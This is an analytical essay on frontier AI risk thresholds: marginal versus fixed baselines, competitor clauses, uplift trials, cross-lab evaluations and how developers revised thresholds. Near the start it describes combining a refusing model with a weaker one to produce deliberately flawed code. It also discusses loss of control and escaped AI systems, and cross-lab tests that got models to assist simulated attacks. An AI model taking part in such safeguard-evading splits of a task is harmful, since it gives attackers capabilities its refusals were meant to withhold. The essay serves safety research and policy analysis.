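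In one experiment, researchers tried to get AI models to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming questions with three possible flaws for each. They asked a well-guarded model, such as Claude 3 Opus, to write a secure program, and then had a weaker open-weight model edit the flaw into it. Claude 3 Opus refused when asked for the flawed program directly. Llama 2 70B, the weaker model, usually tried but succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together the two models succeeded 43% of the time.

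The researchers checked that the improvement didn't come just from splitting the task into parts. When a single model did both parts, Llama 2 70B's success rate stayed at about 3% and Claude 3 Opus's at zero. The gain varied a lot between pairs of models. Mistral 7B could already do 24% of the tasks alone and reached 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral gained nothing from the smallest Claude 3 model.

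The models date from 2024, and another model, GPT-4, judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security professionals would have judged better, but moderate grading errors can't explain a jump from 3% to 43%. A bigger limitation is that the method helps only people who couldn't write the program themselves.

The experiment supports the third criticism only indirectly, because Williams and colleagues considered two equally capable models with weak safeguards, while Jones and colleagues combined a skilled model that refused with an unskilled one that didn't. A skilled model without safeguards would already have both advantages, so a second model like it might add much less. The two would still complement each other if, say, one was better at chemistry and the other at writing software.

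The result also shows that including existing AI in the baseline can make a new model's contribution look much larger, although people usually expect it to look smaller. If an evaluator had tested Claude 3 Opus alone against a world with no AI, it would have shown no uplift on this task, because it refused. Against a world that already contained Llama 2 70B, adding Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate by about 40 points, though this is success on a programming task and not a measure of risk. An evaluator using the fixed baseline would miss this danger unless they also tested the new model in combination with models that attackers already have.

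### Accidents and loss of control

A person planning an attack may need only one good model, so a second one can be redundant. But if a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, or encourages delusions in vulnerable people, the accidental harm depends on how many people use it. When a second company lowers its safeguards, it exposes its own users to a danger they didn't face before. Williams and colleagues think the same may be true of what they call structural risks, which come from the way widespread use of AI changes institutions and incentives.

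They consider it least likely that risk stays level when the danger is that humans lose control of an AI system. Each additional system is another chance for something to go wrong. In their example, a model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second equally risky model could double the probability. If the two are independent, the exact figure is

$$1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%$$

and with ten such models it is about 9.6%. The models might not be independent, because developers use similar methods, and a flaw in those methods could affect all of them at once. Then the second model would add less than a full percentage point. On the other hand, escaped systems might also exchange code or strategies with each other, which would make two of them more than twice as dangerous as one.

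These differences give developers a reason to limit competitor clauses to misuse. OpenAI's clause covers every kind of danger that OpenAI tracks. Its condition that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk comes close to ruling out cases other than misuse, but the text doesn't explicitly exclude them.

### Small shares of a very large risk

Some critics reject the idea of excusing a risk on the grounds that others are already taking it. They compare AI development with research on dangerous viruses. If poor security gives a laboratory a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, running it doesn't become acceptable when an equally careless one opens nearby. They also think this reasoning discourages cooperation. In their view, the best outcome would be an agreement that nobody builds systems with unacceptable risks, but a developer that assumes its rivals will be reckless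 has little reason to seek one.

The laboratory example is persuasive, but the laboratory would also be unacceptable under a correct marginal-risk calculation. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of causing a pandemic, and two have a 21.4% chance. The second laboratory adds ten percentage points, almost as much as it would add if it were the only one. Biosecurity researchers sometimes argue that one more laboratory working with a familiar virus adds little risk, as Williams and colleagues point out, but these researchers work under strict regulation that AI developers don't face.

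The critics' argument is stronger when the shared risk is very high. One might expect each of three similar developers to be responsible for about a third of the total. A simple calculation shows that the marginal figure can be far smaller. Suppose that each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and that any such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The first system to reach that level determines what happens, since if it is safe it prevents the others from doing harm. With three developers, the chance of catastrophe is

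$$(1 - 0.2^3) \times 0.9 = 89.28\%$$

and with two it is

$$(1 - 0.2^2) \times 0.9 = 86.4\%$$

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk. A single developer would already create a 72% risk, so most of the danger comes from having any developer at all.

If only one of the three developers stopped, the risk would fall by less than 3 points. These three small contributions add up to 8.64 points, yet if all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89.28 points. Examining the developers one at a time would miss the remaining 80 points. A rule based only on individual contributions works reasonably well when the total risk is small, as with the ten models above that each carry a 1% risk, but becomes misleading when the total is large. Even so, the third developer's extra 2.88% chance of killing everyone would break both the 0.5-point and the 2-point limits in the opening example.

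The calculation leaves out how developers affect each other. A third competitor might make the other two rush. Suppose each system had a 20% chance of being safe with two developers and a 10% chance with three. The risk with two developers would be 76.8%, and the third would add about 12.5 percentage points instead of 2.88. The calculation also leaves out the chance that one developer stopping would lead the others to stop.

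### How standards could decline

Competitor clauses could weaken safeguards quickly or slowly. In the fast version, which Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom, one company abandons good safeguards and the others relax theirs to avoid a disadvantage. In the slow version, companies make separate decisions that each look harmless, but the total risk gradually rises unnoticed. Williams and colleagues compare this to the proverbial frog in slowly heating water. They think both versions are plausible, particularly if no regulator tracks the total risk.

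Commercial pressure makes it more plausible that small additions to risk add up quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It adds that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, so a company that skips tests doesn't bear all the harm that results.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in such a race chose between safe development and a faster but riskier option. It examines whether their choices depended on the level of risk, their own attitudes to risk, or how the race was going, and finds that falling behind drove people to unsafe choices. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, so they may behave differently from individuals in a game. But a competitor clause makes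 it easier for a company that is falling behind to make the same choice, because the company can cite a competitor's conduct as a reason.

A company might even relax its safeguards before its rivals relax theirs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers whether a developer should count the systems it expects competitors to release. If every developer did, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Anthropic's October 2024 clause already allowed for acting on such expectations.

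Companies also face pressure to keep safeguards in place. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation, and protect it after an accident. Relaxing safeguards could also be legally risky, because a company that removes its safeguards against a danger can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the legal problem with a worker who works at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can say that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other four mines would have caused the cancer anyway. At least four of the owners would have had to protect the worker to prevent the cancer. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues don't predict how courts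 would treat AI developers, but the example shows that courts don't always accept "it would have happened anyway" as a defence, even when it is true.

### Reporting against both baselines

The simplest remedy is for developers to publish two figures for every model. One would give the risk that the model adds to existing systems, and the other would give the increase since the starting world. Applied to the opening examples, the reports would look like this:

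| Release | Added to existing systems | Increase over the starting world | Total annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of ten | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | 1.4% |
| Sixth of ten | 0.4 points | 2.4 points | 3.4% |
| Tenth of ten | 0.4 points | 4.0 points | 5.0% |
| Equal to an unguarded rival | 0.1 points | 4.1 points | 5.1% |

The tenth release and the model that matches a rival's look similar in the last two columns, but the column of additions shows that stopping the tenth release would prevent four times as much risk as stopping the other. The first column alone does not show that the risk had grown fivefold.

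Alaga and Chen ask for slightly less than this, recommending that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. Anthropic's current policy already requires both kinds of analysis when the company relies on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead.

Two figures show the accumulation, but they don't determine who should act on it. All ten developers could publish perfect reports and still release their models. Alaga and Chen's other recommendation addresses this by asking developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, but it is unclear which developer would have to do what.

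### A cap on the total

A binding limit on cumulative risk would stop the increase, as it did at 3% in the opening example. It would also raise the question of how to divide the allowance among developers. The sixth model is no more dangerous than the first, and its developer has to stop only because five other models came first. If developers know that a cap is coming, they have a reason to release models before the allowance runs out.

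A regulator could avoid this by giving each developer a share of the allowed risk, or by letting a company that withdraws an old model add the same amount of risk with a new one. Voluntary frameworks can't do either, because no company can bind its competitors. If a rival's unguarded system has already raised the risk to 5%, a developer that respects a 3% limit can only stop its own work. A regulator could instead order the rival to add safeguards, unless the rival had already published its model's weights.

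Safety regulators in other industries often limit the risk per unit rather than the total. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation standard for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight-hour, and the UK nuclear standard, which treats a risk of death below one in a million per plant-year as broadly acceptable. Risk can still accumulate under these limits, since a hundred plants pose about a hundred times the risk of one, but the limits work because each allowance is tiny. The invented example allows 0.5 percentage points per release, or 5,000 in a million, for a much worse harm than a single death. A per-release limit for AI could be safe too, if it were small enough for the number of releases.

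An evaluator also needs a way to estimate the combined effect of all models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts this for specific cyberattacks, such as ransomware against small businesses. It compares a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant benefit with a world in which all the attackers in the scenario make full use of AI. This is closer to what a cap requires than the usual estimate of what one new model adds, although the results depend heavily on judgement. Ziosi and colleagues list the accumulation of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem in risk management.

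### At least as safe as existing systems

European transport regulation has a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues mention it as an established use of marginal risk. The principle seems to stop risk from creeping upwards, because every new system must be at least as safe as the old ones.

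This works better for railways than for AI. When a new signalling system replaces an old one that was at least as dangerous, the total risk doesn't rise. New AI models often add to the old ones instead of replacing them. If GAMAB meant that a release must not raise the total risk, even the first of the ten models in the opening example would fail. If it meant only that each model must be no more dangerous than the previous one, the other nine could all pass, and the total would still reach 5%.

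The choice of comparison also matters. "State of the art" suggests the best existing system. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. A rule for AI could likewise compare each model with the best-protected model of similar ability, so that one developer's carelessness would not affect other developers' obligations.

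Such a rule would become very demanding as models became more capable. Suppose the reference model's filters let 5% of attackers through, and a new model makes each attacker who gets through twice as likely to succeed. The new model's filters could then let through only 2.5%. After five such doublings, the limit would be about 0.16%. At some point, developers would have to improve society's defences or stop releasing more capable models, which may be what the rule's supporters want.

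Another risk management principle, "globally at least equivalent", could make this less rigid. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it allows an organisation to accept a new risk if the organisation reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. An AI developer could perhaps release a model that slightly increased the danger from biological weapons if the developer also paid for DNA screening that reduced the same danger by more. Offsets between different kinds of harm would be much harder to defend, since it is unclear how many prevented ransomware attacks would make up for a higher chance of a pandemic.

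### Staying slightly ahead of the laxest developer

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than a laxer competitor, it says, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The promise does prevent one kind of race, in which companies repeatedly undercut each other. If every company kept the same promise, none would become the new laxest developer.

The promise to stay ahead adds very little protection of its own, because it lets the other developers fall almost to the level of the least protective one. In the example with five developers, the four careful ones went from stopping 95% of attackers to stopping 51%, and each was still more protective than the fifth. If the fifth then weakened its filters to stop only 40%, the others could go down to 41%. OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk would forbid this, provided that OpenAI judged correctly how many attackers would switch.

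*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly criticizes Microsoft's comparison with open-weight models for making the company's risk assessment "contingent on other companies' risk tolerance".

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards as stringent as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them. If the laxest developer sets that baseline, the others would only have to match that developer, which is an even weaker rule than OpenAI's.

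A single careless developer can drag down even a standard based on the industry average. In the same example, developers at first stop 86% of attackers on average. If the four careful developers relax to that level, the average falls to 78.8%. If they relax to the new average, it falls to 73%, and further rounds move it towards 50%, the careless developer's unchanged rate. Each step looks moderate, and at each one the careful developers can truthfully say they meet the industry average.

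The median, by contrast, is still 95% when four developers are at 95% and one is at 50%, so a developer that promised to match the median would have no reason to relax its own safeguards. The median would fall only if three of the five developers weakened their safeguards.

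## Whether the comparisons can be measured

A developer that promises to match the median safeguards in its industry has to know how good other developers' safeguards are. Every comparison in a framework requires measuring the baseline, whether that is a past year, a rival's model or a well-defended network. The uplift trial is the most rigorous method available.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. They randomly assign volunteers to work either with the model or in a control group without it. If volunteers chose their own group, those who picked the model might also be better at laboratory work, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or that skill had helped them.

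Suppose that a fraction $p_M$ of the volunteers succeed with the model and $p_B$ succeed without it. The researchers can report the uplift as a difference, $p_M - p_B$, or as a ratio, $p_M / p_B$, and the two can give very different impressions. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% doubles it, but only one more person in every hundred succeeds. Raising it from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of only 1.5, but twenty more people in every hundred succeed.

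*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. A statistician from outside the team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and any of the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the web. Both groups attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

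The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) completed all three.

Nine successes are too few to show much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate the web group actually achieved, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard approximation gives the number of people that a better trial would need in each group:

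$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_B(1-p_B) + p_M(1-p_M)\,]}{(p_M - p_B)^2}$$

If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had committed to beforehand. But other results also point to some benefit. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them.

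Whether such a result would trigger stronger safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. This trial would not require them if a developer must add safeguards once testers have demonstrated uplift, but it would if the developer must add them unless testers can rule out a doubling. The thresholds don't settle the matter, because phrases like "significantly help" don't specify an amount, and Hong and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on how much uplift is meaningful.

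#### Choosing the task

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect than the laboratory trial did. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies used models from mid-2025, so better models can't explain the difference, but the different tasks probably do. A chatbot can answer a question about cell culture but can't do the physical work, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

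An evaluator who used only the computer tasks could report about three times as much uplift as one who used the laboratory. Neither study tests everything a weapons threshold covers. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and neither trial required participants to deploy anything.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. Testing a model by itself can therefore overstate how much it would help a novice. But people may learn to use these systems better, so the uplift from a model could grow after its release even if the model doesn't change. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

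Trials are also slow compared with model releases. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the trial was running, and participants had access to them only for its last weeks.

### Recreating a past year

OpenAI's biology threshold compares a novice using its model with a novice using the tools of 2021, but participants in a trial today have access to newer tools. Even ordinary web search now includes AI, because search engines put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries and all known chatbots on the control group's devices and on the laboratory's network. Even so, four of the 76 people in that group reported occasionally using AI tools. Excluding these four didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had their control group search through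 Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries, but couldn't rule out that participants used AI elsewhere.

Blocking chatbots doesn't remove web pages written with AI since 2022, or anything that volunteers learned from a chatbot before they joined. Both would make the control group more capable than its counterpart in 2021, and so make the uplift look smaller. The uplift could instead look larger if people who are used to asking chatbots have become worse at finding things out for themselves. The control group could also watch laboratory videos made since 2021. A trial like this comes closer to Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, than to OpenAI's.

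An evaluator could instead ask experts to estimate how novices would have done in 2021, but the record of such estimates isn't encouraging. In a study that accompanied the laboratory trial, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) expected 12% of the web group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. These forecasts were nearly twice the actual rate for the web group and five times the actual rate for the AI group, even though the forecasters were predicting a trial in their own time. An estimate for 2021 would be at least as hard to make, and no trial could now test it.

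Another option is to measure a control group once and reuse the result. In 2028, researchers could give new volunteers the latest models and compare them with the 76 people who had only the web in 2025. This would at least stop the baseline from drifting. However, people would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups, and differences in the volunteers or the laboratory could be mistaken for uplift. The 2025 result is also imprecise, because with five successes among 76 people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

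### Measuring rivals

Comparing two models is easier in one respect than measuring either against a world without AI. In a relative capability assessment, an evaluator runs the same tests on both models and compares the scores. If the tests are somewhat too easy or too artificial, the flaw affects both scores and may partly cancel out. The method works well when the evaluator can run both models freely, as with an open-weight model or the developer's own previous model.

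In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model didn't reach the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, partly because its results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below the threshold. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below it. This comparison is a sensible way to save work, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it may have misjudged Opus 5.5 too. Modest differences could also add up unnoticed over a series of models unless the evaluator regularly tests models against the threshold itself.

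A competitor clause requires more, because the developer has to assess another company's closed model and its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI tried something close to this in June and July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Conditions were unusually favourable because both companies wanted the exercise to succeed, and each relaxed some of its filters so that the other could finish its tests.

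Even so, neither company thought it could make an exact comparison. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the interface their tools used, and they couldn't run any test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. Their scores came from conversations based on 250 starting prompts, a set they call fairly arbitrary, and they warn that the absolute values mean nothing.

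OpenAI (2025) had similar problems in its half. One test replayed conversations that human testers had designed to get past the defences of OpenAI's own models, so it could reveal some of Claude's weaknesses but would miss any that Claude alone had. In another test, errors by the automated grader distorted the comparison between Claude and o3. Neither report covered GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched before the two reports came out on 27 August.

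The exercise mainly tested how models tend to behave, such as whether they flatter users or cooperate with harmful requests. It didn't measure how much help they could give with a pathogen, so it did not test a competitor clause. But a developer using such a clause would face the same obstacles, and its rival might also refuse to cooperate.

Errors about the rival's safeguards would be more dangerous than errors about its capability. Bowman and colleagues got GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to give detailed help with simulated attacks, but note that external safeguards they didn't test might stop much of this in practice. A developer that relied on such results could believe its rival was less careful than it really was, and relax its own safeguards without good reason. Errors about capability would more often be harmless, because evaluators who don't know a model well tend to get less out of it. They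 would underestimate what attackers can already do and keep their own safeguards strict.

A government institute could avoid some of these problems by testing every company's models with the same tools. OpenAI suggested after the exercise that independent evaluators, including the British and American institutes, could be particularly useful in standardising the tests.

### Measuring defences

Cybersecurity tests often leave out the defenders. AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, had hardened machines but no security team. A threshold can refer to defences that are missing from its test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* lists Meta's 2025 thresholds with the abilities that Meta thought would make each one possible. One threshold is the fully automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best practice, where every update is installed and logging in requires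 more than a password. The corresponding ability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as well as a professional. In these challenges, a hacker looks for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and usually nobody is trying to stop the intrusion.

Another of Meta's outcomes is the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". Testing can show how long the model takes to find a flaw, but an evaluator would also need to know how long defenders take to find and fix the same flaw, which varies between organisations.

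Researchers could design an uplift trial with real defenders by hiring professional hackers to attack copies of a company's network, giving half of the hackers a model, and having a security team respond without knowing which attackers had AI. This would be expensive, and the result would depend on the security team, since the same model might help attackers get past a hospital's security staff but not a bank's.

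Real attacks provide evidence that simulations can't, because the defences are real. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes two cases that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. These cases show that attackers with AI can beat some real defences, but not how often. Getting into 17 organisations would be an 85% success rate if the criminal attacked 20, but less than 1% if he attacked 2,000. The AI agent scanned thousands of possible entry points, so there may have been many targets.

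### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is harder to measure than any of these. It compares the actual pace of AI progress with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little, and nobody can observe that second pace any more.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. This made the threshold more relevant to the danger but harder to test. A company can measure productivity with an ordinary uplift trial, by giving the latest model to some engineers and not to others. It can't test overall progress this way, because it would have to split into two separate companies and compare the AI each one built.

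Productivity figures are a poor substitute because coding is only part of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an eightfold figure for the lines of code that each engineer contributed per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain in coding could have a modest effect on research. Suppose that coding takes 40% of the time needed to develop a better model, and that nothing else gets faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

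$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/8} \approx 1.54$$

which is well short of a doubling. (The 40% is invented.)

If progress speeds up, the company still has to work out why. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of training grows ninefold in a normal year, or 27-fold if AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. Growth would also be 27-fold, with no contribution from AI, if algorithms improved at the usual rate but the company bought enough chips to increase its computing power ninefold rather than threefold. Anthropic can separate these two cases because it knows how many chips it bought. Separating the effect of AI from that of hiring more researchers or having a particularly good idea would be much harder.

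#### METR's review of the evidence

In February 2026, before this threshold had its present wording, Anthropic said that showing a model was below its existing AI research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the tests for autonomous work that the tests could no longer show whether it was below the threshold. That month's Risk Report therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

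METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the Risk Report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer, so even 16 identical answers couldn't show that the chance was very low.

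Five of the 16 employees initially chose something higher than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but didn't question the employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although, according to METR (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of those conversations. It also thought the survey's wording could have encouraged low answers, since the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

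Anthropic had argued that AI couldn't fully automate research. METR's most important objection, which would have applied even to a perfect survey, was that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might become much faster without any researcher being replaced. The current acceleration threshold covers this possibility.

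METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model won't have months of use to draw on.

#### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

METR recommended tracking measures such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might reveal an acceleration earlier than a survey would. Anthropic monitors the pace of its own progress, but the results have become harder to interpret. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that progress was less than twice as fast as before AI began to speed it up, but that it was less confident of this than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)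 reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research.

In September, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to replace its research staff, and found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. To identify such an acceleration, Anthropic has to measure the pace, separate AI's contribution from everything else, and show that the change has lasted. Waiting to see whether the change lasts helps prevent false alarms, since one good model can make a few months look exceptional, but it also causes a delay. If Anthropic needed six months of data to be sure that progress had doubled, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would have happened by then. Anthropic can avoid the delay by acting on a forecast, as its policy allows, but a forecast is easier to dispute.

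Anthropic said that outside tests agreed with its finding. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days and gave it five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used these to help assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It said it wasn't verifying compliance with any threshold. Performance on five tasks is useful evidence of what a model could contribute, but the threshold depends on how fast a whole company is progressing.

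### Thresholds stated as probabilities

A developer could try to avoid these comparisons by setting a limit on harm directly. It might promise, for example, to keep the probability of its model causing a billion-dollar cyberattack below a certain level each year. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues found these risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improve.

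A risk threshold may still need a baseline. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. To apply this rule, the developer has to estimate what the likelihood would have been without the system. A limit on the total probability of harm needs no baseline, but the developer then has to estimate the effect of everyone else's models and defences as well as its own.

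The uncertainties also multiply. Suppose that an analyst estimates the risk of an attack by multiplying four quantities, such as how many people want to attack and how likely they are to succeed at each of three stages. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of

$$3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$$

A best estimate of 1% would then mean anything from about 0.1% to 9%, so a threshold within that range would be hard to apply.

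*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using Bayesian networks to organise such estimates. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on. Analysts fill in the tables from tests of the AI model, attempts to misuse it and other evidence, and can update any part of the network when they learn more. The paper illustrates the method with phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to steal a password or other information.

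A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 60% of attackers use AI. They write a convincing message 80% of the time, while attackers without AI manage it 30% of the time. Email filters let through 20% of all messages. A person who receives a convincing message gives away a password 10% of the time, and a person who receives a clumsy one does so 2% of the time. The share of convincing messages is

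$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

and the chance that a message succeeds is

$$0.2 \times (0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.02) = 1.36\%$$

A developer now wants to release a model that writes a convincing message 90% of the time, and every attacker who already uses AI would switch to it. An analyst can produce the comparisons that different frameworks require by changing one or two entries in the network.

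| Situation | Chance that a message succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0.88% |
| Attackers use existing AI | 1.36% |
| Attackers use the new model | 1.46% |
| Attackers use the new model, and filters let through half as many messages | 0.73% |

The new model raises the risk by about 0.1 percentage points compared with existing AI, while AI as a whole has raised it by nearly 0.6 points compared with a world without AI. If the filters also improved, the total risk would be lower than it was before anyone used AI. With a shared network, people who prefer different baselines can at least agree on the underlying estimates.

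The network also shows which estimates most affect the result. If the share of attackers using AI rose from 60% to 80% after the release, the chance of success would rise from 1.46% to 1.65%. In this example, wider use of AI among attackers would do more harm than improvements to the AI they already use. A benchmark that tested only message quality would not measure the effect of wider use.

None of this makes the inputs more accurate. Phishing is a favourable case because attackers send so many messages that analysts can check many of the estimates against records. A network for biological weapons would have to be based on very few past attacks, and one for runaway AI research would have no past cases at all. The developer also has a commercial interest in the result, and a small change to an uncertain input can decide it. With a limit of 1.5%, the new phishing model would pass if 60% of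 attackers used AI and fail if 80% did, and that share is hard to measure because criminals don't usually answer surveys about the software they use.

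## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Between 2024 and 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI approached several of the fixed thresholds in their developers' frameworks and passed some of them. In some cases the companies kept the threshold and applied the safeguards they had promised. In others they rewrote the description of the dangerous ability so that the new model no longer fit it, or kept the description but required less of themselves when a model did fit.

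### Anthropic's replication threshold

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for ASL-3 safeguards once a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. The policy defined this as succeeding at half of a list of test tasks. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus before releasing it in March 2024, the model failed at least three of the five tasks then in use, though it made partial progress on some.

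In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint, a level of ability that calls for more testing and preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It set the checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, the company would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 standard for security. It would also test whether the model had reached the threshold for automated AI research and specify the safeguards for that threshold in more detail. Replication became one example of the abilities for which the checkpoint might serve as a warning.

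Anthropic's stated reason was that replication at the level it had described didn't warrant ASL-3 safeguards. This is plausible, because a model that can install itself on a server is much less dangerous than one that can also earn the money to rent more servers and hide from their owners, and it is hard to tell the two apart with a few short tasks.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy gives this explanation some support. Anthropic had already replaced the original tasks, which were placeholders, with ones it thought gave a stronger assessment, though it acknowledged that on one reading the policy had required an amendment first. The review also found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. A company discovers problems like these only by using its policy. But some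 of the solutions also gave Anthropic more room. It extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and concluded more generally that its policies needed more flexibility.

### The ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to consider whether a model had reached the company's threshold for helping beginners with biological weapons. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Anthropic also had to allow for improvements that outsiders could make after the release, such as better prompting.

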